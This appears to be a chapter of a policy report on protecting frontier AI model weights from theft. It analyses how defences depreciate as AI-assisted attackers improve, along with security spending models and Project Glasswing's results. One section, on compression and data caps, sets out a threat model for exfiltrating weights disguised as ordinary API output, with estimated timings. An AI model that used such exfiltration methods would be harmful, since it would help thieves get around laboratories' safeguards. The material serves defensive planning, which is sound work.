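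A security measure that has lost value still works as designed, so maintenance does not restore its value. The laboratory can measure the loss by keeping an unchanged copy of its defences and attacking that copy with each new generation of models.

### Sorting measures by what stops the attacker

If an attacker had an unlimited number of experts working around the clock for free, defences that work only by making an attack slow or difficult would fail. Others would hold until the experts found a flaw, and a few would hold however many experts there were.

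| Group | What stops the attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Effort barriers | Lack of time or skill | Patching within weeks, secrecy about how a system works, alerts that people read |
| Ordinary software | No flaw that the attacker knows of | Operating systems, sandboxes, programs that check passwords and permissions |
| Structural limits | Something that skill does not remove | Fewer connections, few copies of the weights, hardware caps on outgoing data, approval by two people, formally verified code |

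A measure's group depends on how the laboratory builds it, so two measures with the same name can belong to different groups. For example, a data cap built into the network hardware is a structural limit, but a cap enforced by a program on the same machine as the weights is ordinary software.

Effort barriers should lose value fastest, because they protect only by requiring skilled work, which AI makes easier to supply. Ordinary software defenses should lose value more slowly, because attackers can only find flaws that exist. Structural limits should last longest, though they can fail for reasons that have little to do with hacking.

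### Effort barriers

Patching within a deadline protects a laboratory only if attackers need longer than the deadline to build an exploit. If they need less time, each flaw leaves the laboratory exposed for the difference.

| Patch deadline | Exploit takes ten days | Exploit takes one day | Exploit takes two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (SL2) | 11 days exposed | 20 days | 20.9 days |
| 7 days (SL3) | 0 days | 6 days | 6.9 days |
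| 1 day | 0 days | 0 days | 0.9 days |

SL3's seven-day patching deadline fully protects against an attacker who needs ten days to exploit a flaw. It loses most of its value against an attacker who needs one day, and cutting that time to two hours gains the attacker little more. Mythos Preview typically needed about two hours to exploit flaws in V8's sandbox, so the deadline has already lost nearly all its value for flaws of that kind. Only faster patching can now reduce the exposure to them.

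A laboratory's exposure grows with the number of flaws it has to patch. If three critical patches come out at random times in a 30-day month, and the attacker can exploit each flaw at once, a laboratory with a seven-day patching deadline has at least one open flaw about 55 percent of the time. With a one-day deadline, it has one about 10 percent of the time.

Alerts that people must read lose value as intrusions get faster. Suppose an alarm sounds as soon as an intrusion begins, and a security team takes 12 hours on average to respond, with the same chance of responding in each hour until it does. On Zero Energy, this hypothetical team would have had a 97 percent chance of interrupting a run of GPT-6 Astra's median length (42.6 hours). For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out within a few months of GPT-6 Astra, the chance would have been 72 percent for the median run (15.4 hours) and 36 percent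 for the fastest. The team would have failed to interrupt about ten times as many runs of median length for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6 Astra.

Secrecy about how a system works is harder to test. The nearest evidence comes from SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering of software whose source code is private. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 44 percent of the tasks at the first attempt, and GPT-6 Astra failed 12 percent. If failures are a rough guide to the protection that secrecy gives, one model generation removed almost three quarters of it. Secrecy is also lost at once if a former employee explains the system to somebody. RAND still asks laboratories at SL4 to treat details of their weight protection as sensitive, which takes little effort and slows some attackers down, but that secrecy should not be counted as one of SL4's independent layers.

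Effort barriers keep much of their value against most attackers, who still lack a good model or use one badly. Some barriers can also move out of this group. If software cuts off a suspicious account within seconds, the defence depends much less on the intruder's speed and more on whether the intruder can fool or disable the software. SL4 therefore calls for hardware protection of monitoring logs, so that an intruder with administrator powers cannot erase the evidence.

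### Ordinary software

Ordinary software can lose its value as a security measure suddenly. A sandbox with no known flaw stops almost everybody, but once someone finds a flaw, it may not stop anyone who has the exploit. The protection returns when the maker publishes a fix and the laboratory installs it. Depreciation here means that, on any given day, a particular attacker is more likely than before to have a working exploit.

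That chance was not low before AI. RAND counted almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities with the highest severity rating over a decade, or about eight a day. Few of them affect any one laboratory, so RAND also looked at OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic and that specialists examine closely. In the nine years after its developers began grading flaws by severity, they reported 21 serious flaws, about one every five months.

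Each of those flaws existed before it was reported. A developer who had found a quarter of them five years early, the typical head start in RAND's 2017 study, would have had about three unreported flaws at any time. RAND concluded that capable attackers probably have several unreported vulnerabilities available at once. AI tools that search for flaws give the same advantage to attackers who could never have employed such developers, though they also help defenders find and repair flaws.

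The usual response is to use several independent layers of security. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker has the same chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is that chance raised to the power of the number of layers.

| Chance that the attacker can defeat any one layer | Two layers | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent | Almost zero |
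| 50 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 80 percent | 64 percent | 41 percent | 17 percent |

Extra layers of security delay attackers considerably, but better attack tools weaken all the layers at once. If an attacker's chance of breaching each layer rises from 10 to 50 percent, the chance of breaching four layers rises 625-fold. The layers also need to be independent. Four programs on one operating system share its flaws, so one exploit for the system may defeat them all.

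This is why RAND changes its approach at SL4. At the points that matter most for security, it no longer trusts guarantees that depend on software or general-purpose hardware, and it wants the critical ones built into specialised hardware. It also wants the laboratory to shrink the exposed part of the system until people can review what is left, often by hand, which reduces productivity and convenience in ways the lower levels do not.

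### Structural limits

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the simplest structural limit. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, a laboratory with 20 copies has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one, and a laboratory with five has a 4.9 percent chance. If attackers improve and the risk per copy doubles, those chances rise to 33 percent and 9.6 percent, but going from 20 copies to five still cuts the risk by more than two thirds.

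Formally verified code comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification for every input, so no amount of searching will turn up a violation of a property the proof covers. An attacker can still look for something the specification left out, or attack the unverified hardware and software around the code. RAND asks for formal verification only at SL5, and only for key hardware components.

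Approval by two people is the least secure of the structural limits. An honest colleague who refuses a suspicious request stops even a skilled dishonest researcher. But if people approve requests by clicking in a program, the rule is two layers of ordinary software, and an intruder can get past it by taking over two accounts, without anyone's cooperation. An intruder with an independent 20 percent chance of taking over each account gets both 4 percent of the time, and one with a 40 percent chance gets both 16 percent of the time.

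The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how useful these limits are. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. Some called caps on outgoing data extremely useful and said they need not hamper legitimate work, while others thought caps were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that reduced productivity and collaboration the most.

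*AI Security Priorities* reports a similar pattern. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank areas of work by importance, and three of the top ten would strengthen structural limits. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data while a chip works on it, came fourth. A tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The six areas that the experts rated most cost-effective were mostly guidance, testing and information sharing, and included none of these three, which suggests that long-lasting protection is expensive.

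### Compression and data caps

A data cap works by making theft slow, so it protects less if a thief can shrink the file of model weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimated how much smaller a thief could make it. A thief can compress the weights more than engineers normally would, because the stolen model doesn't have to run in its compressed form. The thief can use extra time and computing power to restore it later.

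The threat model assumes that the attacker has already broken into a server that answers customers and can read the weights, but has no physical access, so the weights must leave over the network. The laboratory lets out only as much data as its customers need and inspects all of it. The attacker therefore has to disguise the weights as ordinary answers and send them to accounts it controls. Each day the laboratory has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing, and the attack fails if that happens before the copy is complete.

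The time needed, in days, is

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights, c the number of times smaller the thief makes them, E the data that each account receives in a day, N the number of accounts and s the share of that data that can carry stolen material. Brown and colleagues assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights, about 3.6 terabytes, with 200,000 accounts under the attacker's control, a tenth of the data usable and 32-fold compression. The result depends heavily on what kind of answers the service sends.

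| What customers receive | Original size | 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For a service that sends only text, the chance of finishing unnoticed rises from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent under the same cap and monitoring.

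These are rough estimates, and the evidence for 32-fold compression of a frontier model is thin. Brown and colleagues tested the method mainly on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5 to 54.9 after roughly 14-fold compression, and to 48.4 after roughly 28-fold. Random weights would score 25.6. A model with seven billion weights did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 after only about 11-fold compression, though it received much less repair afterwards. Early measurements on a model with 70 billion weights suggested that bigger models may be easier to compress, but they did not run the full tests on it.

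A thief who wants the frontier model for its lead over free ones may not find a damaged copy worth the trouble. The estimates also leave out the chance that the thief's activity on the server reveals the attack. But RAND already advised planners to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is, and given the new results, ten looks like a sensible minimum.

Once a file is compressed, RAND's suggested SL3 ceiling protects it for much longer than the illustrative SL3 quota. Under the quota, an intruder with all 50 accounts needs 20 months to steal a one-terabyte file, but only about 19 days after 32-fold compression and six days after 100-fold. The ceiling, 1 percent of the file's size per year, would still delay a thief by about three years after 32-fold compression and one year after 100-fold.

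A laboratory can recover the lost time by moving the cap. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that turn its output into images or speech, so that only text has to leave the protected machines. By their assumptions, a thief limited to text would need 188 days even with 32-fold compression, compared with 118 days for a thief who can use both text and images but no compression. Larger models also take longer to copy. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, would take about 56 percent longer than the one in the table.

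Protecting the weights themselves proved less promising. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together, made theft harder. The researchers found a way round this for one part of a model, but a whole model was much harder to recover. They had most success with a hidden mark that records when and where a copy was made. The mark survived further training, but they did not test it against somebody trying to remove it. It could prove a theft only if the laboratory could examine the stolen copy, which an intelligence service would be unlikely to allow.

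The data cap lost value because researchers found a better way to compress files. The thief needed no new hacking skills, so a planner who watched only cyber benchmarks would have missed the change.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

A laboratory also has to decide how much to spend as its measures fade. The best-known economic model of that decision comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It uses four quantities:

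- v, the chance that an attack succeeds if the organisation adds no new security
- L, the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks
- z, the amount spent on new security
- S, the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending

The expected benefit of spending is the loss it avoids, and the organisation should choose z to make the benefit minus the cost as large as possible:

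[v − S] L − z

The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces S. In one of the simpler versions,

S = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much security a dollar buys. With amounts in millions of dollars, an α of 0.1 means that the first $10 million halves the chance of a breach. The next $10 million cuts it only from a half to a third of the original, since each further dollar helps less than the one before. Spending should stop when one more dollar would avoid exactly a dollar of expected loss, which happens at

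z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

Suppose an invented laboratory has v = 0.2, L = 1,000 and α = 0.1. Its best spending is $34.7 million, which leaves a 4.5 percent chance of a breach. Some years later, attackers have improved and the weights are worth more, so v = 0.4 and L = 3,000. Each dollar of security also buys half as much, so α = 0.05. The old spending now leaves a 14.6 percent chance of a breach. The best spending is now $134.9 million, which leaves a 5.2 percent chance.

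| Change from the starting case | Breach chance at the old $34.7 million | Best spending | Breach chance at best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 percent | $34.7 million | 4.5 percent |
| Attacks succeed twice as often (v = 0.4) | 8.9 percent | $53.2 million | 6.3 percent |
| Loss is three times as large (L = 3,000) | 4.5 percent | $67.5 million | 2.6 percent |
| A dollar buys half as much (α = 0.05) | 7.3 percent | $43.2 million | 6.3 percent |
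| All three | 14.6 percent | $134.9 million | 5.2 percent |

The rising value of the weights causes the largest single increase in spending. The separate effects of the three changes add up to about $60 million, but together the changes add $100 million because they compound. A laboratory that kept its old budget would save $100 million but raise its expected loss by about $284 million.

### When weaker measures justify more spending

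In the worked case, a fall in α raised the best spending, but this happens only while vLα is above 4. Below 4, each dollar buys so little protection that the laboratory does better to spend less as α falls, and once vLα reaches 1 it should spend nothing. For the starting laboratory, with vL = 200, the best spending rises and then falls as α decreases, if nothing else changes.

| Cost of halving the breach chance | α | vLα | Best spending | Breach chance |
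|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1 | 20 | $34.7 million | 4.5 percent |
| $20 million | 0.05 | 10 | $43.2 million | 6.3 percent |
| $50 million | 0.02 | 4 | $50 million | 10 percent |
| $100 million | 0.01 | 2 | $41.4 million | 14.1 percent |
| $200 million | 0.005 | 1 | Nothing | 20 percent |

In this version of the model, the share of vL worth spending on security peaks at a quarter, where vL is the loss the laboratory would expect with no new security.

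When a laboratory's human-read alerts, which are an effort barrier, start missing more attacks, it may be right to hire more analysts at first. If attacks keep getting faster, the table implies that the money will eventually be better spent on a measure with a higher α, such as an automatic cut-off.

The model contains another reason to abandon some defences. Gordon and Loeb also used a formula in which very vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the information is safe enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little. A stray copy of the weights on a poorly guarded research server may be above that range, in which case deleting it is better than defending it.

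### Time and adapting attackers

Gordon and Loeb modelled a single spending decision against a threat that does not change. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis over time in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*. In their model, spending builds a stock of security that lasts for years but shrinks by some percentage each year, and the organisation spends more to top it up. The stock is at its best size when the last dollar spent prevents just enough loss each year to cover that dollar's yearly loss of value and the return it could have earned elsewhere.

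In the model, faster depreciation leaves a laboratory with less security and a bigger annual bill. The starting laboratory has an expected loss of $200 million a year and could earn a 7 percent return elsewhere. If its security loses 10 percent of its value a year, it should hold a stock worth about $98 million and spend $10 million a year to maintain it, which leaves a 1.8 percent yearly chance of a breach. At 33 percent a year, it should hold $61 million and spend $20 million a year, with a 2.8 percent chance. At 60 percent, it should hold $45 million and spend $27 million a year, with a 3.7 percent chance.

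Krutilla and colleagues used depreciation rates of 10 to 33 percent a year, based on how often organisations replace their computers. They acknowledged that there was little data, and that security software goes out of date partly because the threats change. For a laboratory facing AI-equipped attackers, a three-year computer replacement cycle is probably a poor guide to how long an alert system stays useful. Giving each group of measures its own rate would make more sense, with a high rate for effort barriers and a low one for hardware limits. Even then, the model would assume that the laboratory can replace lost security at the old price. If α has also fallen, the same spending buys less security.

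Attackers can choose their targets, so it is strange to assume a fixed threat. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. With such an attacker, the original model recommends too little spending over a wide range of starting vulnerabilities. The best amount can be as high as the whole potential loss, and it jumps from zero to that maximum as the system's vulnerability changes. This is probably because a partial defence leaves the attack profitable, while a slightly stronger one makes the attacker give up. A state that wants a laboratory's model weights for reasons other than profit would be harder to deter.

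### Criticisms of the model

The most quoted result of the Gordon–Loeb model is that an organisation should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. Gordon and Loeb proved this for two families of formulas and left open whether it holds in general. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it does not, by constructing a formula that satisfies all their conditions and makes it worth spending up to 50 percent. By relaxing one technical condition, he got close to 100 percent. He also pointed out that there is no reason to think any of the formulas describes a real organisation.

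Colorado State University's lecture slides *Gordon-Loeb Models* make the same criticism more bluntly, saying that the model comes from economic concepts "without using any data". The model remains popular, and a 2025 article from the University of Maryland, where Gordon and Loeb developed it, calls it "a well-established framework" for deciding how much to invest. Nobody has measured α for an AI laboratory, so the dollar amounts in the worked case are much less useful than its lesson that value, vulnerability and fading security measures together push spending up.

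Frontier weights also fall outside the conditions Gordon and Loeb set for their analysis. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because a decision-maker facing such a loss would pay extra to avoid the risk. They also counted only the organisation's own losses. Krutilla and colleagues describe a 2015 extension in which the most that is worth spending for society as a whole exceeds the organisation's own expected loss once the harm to others is at least 172 percent of that loss. Theft of a model that is good at breaking into networks could easily do that much harm to people who have no say in the laboratory's budget.

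The smooth formula fits structural limits especially poorly. Under it, every extra dollar makes a breach slightly less likely, which is roughly true of hiring analysts or patching faster. But a separate building for the weights, or a chip that physically cannot release them, protects nothing until it is finished, and some of these projects take years. A laboratory that judged each month's spending by that month's improvement in security would keep buying effort barriers and never start on structural limits, which last longer.

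## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The argument for a rising protection level assumes that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Military scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence–defence balance, and they usually express it as a ratio of costs. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome every $1 million spent on defence, the ratio is 3 to 1.

Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on the defender's goal and opponents. AI could make defense easier for a web browser maker, which wants fewer successful attacks across a billion users, and harder for a laboratory that must prevent the theft of even one file.

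### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between offense and defense can change when both sides increase their existing efforts. They imagine a country building a wall along its border. Walling half the border achieves little, because an invader can go around it, so the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first.

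They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and removes D of them, also at random. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is

S = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has found everything. In a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker can expect nine zero-days, because the defender has probably missed nearly all of the attacker's ten. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number is back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it is zero.

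An AI tool that makes attackers and defenders ten times as productive could help either side. If each used to find five flaws and now finds 50, the attacker's stock of zero-days rises from about five to 25. If each used to find ten and now finds 100, the stock falls from nine to none. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

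The analysis rests on three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort. Relaxing the first assumption helps the defender, because if both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender's fixes remove more of the flaws the attacker has found. OpenAI's October search of Linux is weak evidence of such overlap, since 38 percent of the flaws it exploited were already known, though some of those may have come from OpenAI's own earlier runs.

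The older view was that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, so searching for flaws did defenders little good. They accept this argument when little effort goes into searching. RAND's 2017 study of zero-days, which predates AI searches, also supports the older view.

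Recent discoveries suggest that much important software is still on the part of the curve where attackers gain. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Months later, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as serious. Some of those may be in newer code, but if defenders had already found most of the flaws, the second search should have found far fewer.

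### Reasons to doubt a single answer

Zero-days are only one part of the contest. Lohn (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict, some helping attackers and some helping defenders, and finds no single answer about which side will gain more. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers also thinks the outcome is "not predetermined". He says AI has mostly helped defenders so far, by sorting through huge numbers of warnings and responding to attacks in real time, but gives three reasons why that might change.

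The first is the cost of running the strongest models. If the best results need a lot of computing power, an attacker can afford to use it on one part of a network, but a defender can't afford to use it everywhere. OpenAI's October run cost $1.2 million for 7 percent of the code of one program. At that price, a defender with 100 comparable programs would pay about $121 million, while an attacker would need to pay for only one. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because the price includes building exploits, which a defender can often skip, and because one repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it. Withers' point applies better to code that only one organisation uses.

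Withers' second reason is speed. An AI that carries out a whole attack without people leaves defenders less time to react, as GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour median run on Zero Energy suggests. Defenders can automate too, but his third reason is that AI systems still make mistakes, which matter less to attackers. An attacker loses almost nothing if its agent crashes a stranger's server, while a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a training run could set a laboratory back by days. Laboratory staff will therefore want to approve such actions, which takes time.

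These reasons need not always hold. Withers thinks the balance between attackers and defenders will differ from tool to tool, and that decisions about research and release can shift it. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners, counting itself, for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and pledged another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

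Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used the Glasswing launch as a natural experiment. He compared the number of flaws that the 13 named firms published each month from October 2025 to September 2026 with the number published by 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from all its models, so none of them could have joined. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' published flaws rose by about 120 percent, or about 36 more a month per firm. High-impact flaws rose by about 150 percent. The same comparison with a pretend launch date one year earlier showed no effect, which makes the result more credible.

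Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the rise was only about 40 percent, and a gap that size would appear by chance nearly one time in ten if access made no difference. This figure covers only the first two months because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June, possibly including some of the 26. Relative to the Chinese firms, the rise was roughly 27 percent in the first of those months and 68 percent in the second, so the two comparisons are closer than the headline figures. The firms outside China could also use the best public American models, so 40 percent is the better estimate of what the restricted model added to tools already on sale, at least at first.

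Internal finds at the average partner firm rose from about four a month to 32, but this was only about a third of the total increase. Most of the rest came from outsiders without access to Mythos Preview, many of them newcomers with no credited finds in 2024. They may have been using better public models. If they preferred to search famous American products, the comparison with Chinese firms would count their work as an effect of Glasswing. Mosk regards the internal finds as the most direct evidence that Mythos Preview produced new discoveries.

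The launch probably had the side effect of helping other companies too. Researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend, but people who earn bounties for finding flaws seem to have moved to software that the model had not yet searched.

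### Whether attackers lost anything

The share of the partners' published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4 percent, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The lower share therefore doesn't show that defenders prevented more attacks. For example, if attackers exploit six flaws a month, the share is 1.5 percent when the firms publish 400 flaws and 0.7 percent when they publish 900.

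Attackers were not using the extra flaws, so removing them may prevent future attacks, but Mosk found no fall in the number of zero-days that attackers exploited, about four a month. Most zero-days in use between April and September were ready before the launch, so any benefit should come later. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate change either way, though they do rule out a doubling of attacks.

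Published exploit code rose by about two thirds in the comparison with firms outside China, roughly in line with published flaws. Attackers learn where to look from every published flaw. When suppliers publish more repairs, a laboratory that installs them promptly is better off, but a slow one may be worse off.

### Finding is not fixing

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month from the 13 firms. Some of the gap comes from the customary 90-day wait before publication, which gives the software's maker time to prepare a fix. The rest may be flaws that nobody has had time to repair.

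Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows where work is accumulating. These are its figures for high- and critical-severity flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Sent to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Each stage isn't strictly a subset of the one before, because some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had checked them. But there is clearly a shortage of people. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

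The backlog has grown since. A post archived by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, quotes Anthropic's public dashboard as listing 1,596 reported flaws of all severities on 22 May, of which maintainers had repaired 97. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the totals were 5,087 and 629. The number of unrepaired flaws had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers repaired about three flaws a day over those five months, and at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more.

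Anthropic counts only the repairs it knows about, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true backlog is smaller than reported. Outsiders have found the figures hard to check. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, noticed that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while its public list of repaired flaws stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks.

Slow repair changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, because their formula treats a flaw that the defender finds as gone. If the defender repairs only a share r of what it finds, the attacker can use

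S = A × (N − rD) / N

flaws, some of them known to the defender and still open. For a program with 100 flaws, the attacker's stock is then as follows.

| Flaws that each side finds | All repaired | Half repaired | 12 percent repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, better search tools on both sides keep helping attackers, however good the tools become. Anthropic's dashboard showed that 12 percent of reported flaws had been repaired as of November. Many of the reports were recent, so the eventual share should be higher, but how much higher matters more to the balance between attackers and defenders than the next improvement in finding flaws.

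Large companies are doing much better than volunteers at fixing flaws. Mosk found no sign that Glasswing firms took longer to fix flaws reported through one big bounty programme, and his data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributors, who package the system for users, still shipped fixes in a median of one day. These measures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and published, so they would miss any growing backlog of unpublished ones. Anthropic also reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those customers were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for anyone else.

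### A trial in the British government

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how nine public bodies spent a month scanning their published code with frontier models, with help from specialists at AISI and the NCSC. The scans produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. Some findings were already known and under control, but others were new and critical, including one that could have let an outsider run code on the system that updates an important digital service, and perhaps steal the credentials stored there. The departments repaired every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

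Each team built its own system. One passed every finding through six AI stages, each challenging the stage before, and a person then checked what was left. Another ran ordinary scanning tools first, then used a model to judge whether several small weaknesses added up to a serious one.

The organisers concluded that system design mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when the task is well designed. This helps defenders who can't get the strongest model, but it helps attackers equally. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries.

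The trial also ran into the repair problem. Agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and each department still had to test and install fixes for the real ones through its normal process. The organisers think AI can help write fixes but warn against overwhelming the people who review them.

### Patching within hours

The same article reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates as years of neglected flaws come to light together. He recommends automatic updates wherever possible, starting with internet-facing systems and working inwards, and updates that need no restart. After the Zero Energy results, his deputy Peter Haigh wrote for the NCSC that frontier AI had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive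 Capabilities* reports that Haigh's advice includes finding and dealing with flaws "within hours, not days".

That is much faster than the seven days RAND allows at SL3, and it has drawbacks. Testing an update takes time, and an untested one can break the system it was meant to protect. Installing updates quickly also leaves less time to notice that an attacker has tampered with them, which is a real danger for an organisation with many suppliers. A sensible compromise is to quickly update the systems that outsiders can reach and rely on isolation to protect the rest.

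Besides patching, Haigh tells organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, retire old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and make sure they can cut off a compromised system while keeping critical services running. In its annual review, as summarised in techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the NCSC accepts that people can't find and patch every flaw as fast as machines discover them. Its long-term answer is technology that rules out whole classes of flaw. It also expects well-resourced organisations to gain the most from defensive AI, while those with old technology fall behind and attract more attackers.

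### The laboratory as a defender

An AI laboratory seems to be the best-placed defender. It has its strongest model before anyone outside does, and can run it without the safeguards that apply to customers. It also has money and chips. Because it owns much of its code, it can fix a flaw and install the fix the same day, without having to persuade a volunteer maintainer or wait 90 days. Nor does it have to send its source code to another company. Anthropic has already scanned open-source projects that underpin much of its infrastructure, and has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts in future.

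Some of the most important suppliers to frontier AI laboratories have also had help. Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were launch partners of Glasswing, and the laboratories depend heavily on chips, cloud services and operating systems from organisations like these.

The first of three things working against the laboratory is how fast its systems change. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody adds flaws during the search, but researchers at a laboratory write new code all day, increasingly with AI. If their changes add 50 flaws a month and a monthly scan removes 80 percent of the flaws present, the number left after each scan settles at 12 or 13. Doubling the pace of change would double that number.

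Suppliers outside the trusted circle are another weakness. The laboratory can't scan the private code of a small hosting company or a maker of office software, so even a model that is excellent at finding flaws doesn't help unless someone else is allowed to use it on that code. The Fireworks breaches began with that kind of supplier.

The last disadvantage is the most serious. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the attacker's success by the number of zero-days, which suits a browser maker because fewer zero-days mean fewer victims. A thief who wants a model's weights needs only enough zero-days to get through once. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently has a 99 percent chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker can then expect to hold about one flaw that the defender missed, and has a 63 percent chance of holding at least one.

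Independent layers reduce that chance, and so does any overlap between the flaws the two sides find. But finding flaws protects model weights less well than it protects most software, and a laboratory gains more from using AI elsewhere, such as to monitor its own network. No published test has had one frontier model defend a network against another. If defensive models can spot and isolate an intruder within minutes, they would help a laboratory more than any number of repaired flaws, because a thief has to stay inside the network long enough to copy a very large file.

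I tentatively conclude that AI helps a leading laboratory more than it helps most defenders, but that it gives even more help to a thief who needs to succeed only once, unless the laboratory uses its early access well.

### A head start that runs out

The advantage of having the strongest model first lasts until attackers have something similar. Suppose again that a program has 100 flaws. With old tools, attackers and the laboratory each find ten, so attackers can expect to have nine zero-days. The laboratory then gets a new model and finds and repairs 90 flaws, while attackers still find ten and can expect one zero-day. When attackers get an equally good model, they also find 90 flaws and can expect nine zero-days again. If the laboratory has found and repaired 99 flaws by then, they can expect 0.9.

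The benefit of early access therefore depends on which repairs the laboratory finishes during it. Finding flaws without repairing them gives the laboratory no advantage once attackers can find them too, and may leave it worse off if someone steals the list.

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's exploit-building performance on ExploitBench in August, about four months after Mythos Preview. Developers customarily get 90 days to prepare a fix, and SL2 allows customers another 21 days to install it. If both took the full time, a flaw found on the first day would be patched about nine days before GLM-5.3 caught up, and flaws found later would have less margin or none. The Australian Signals Directorate had warned in the spring that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors trail the frontier by many months.

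Anthropic described Glasswing as a chance to give the most important defenders an advantage before other companies developed similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced 150 more organisations in June, eight weeks after the launch, so they had about half as long to prepare as the launch partners.

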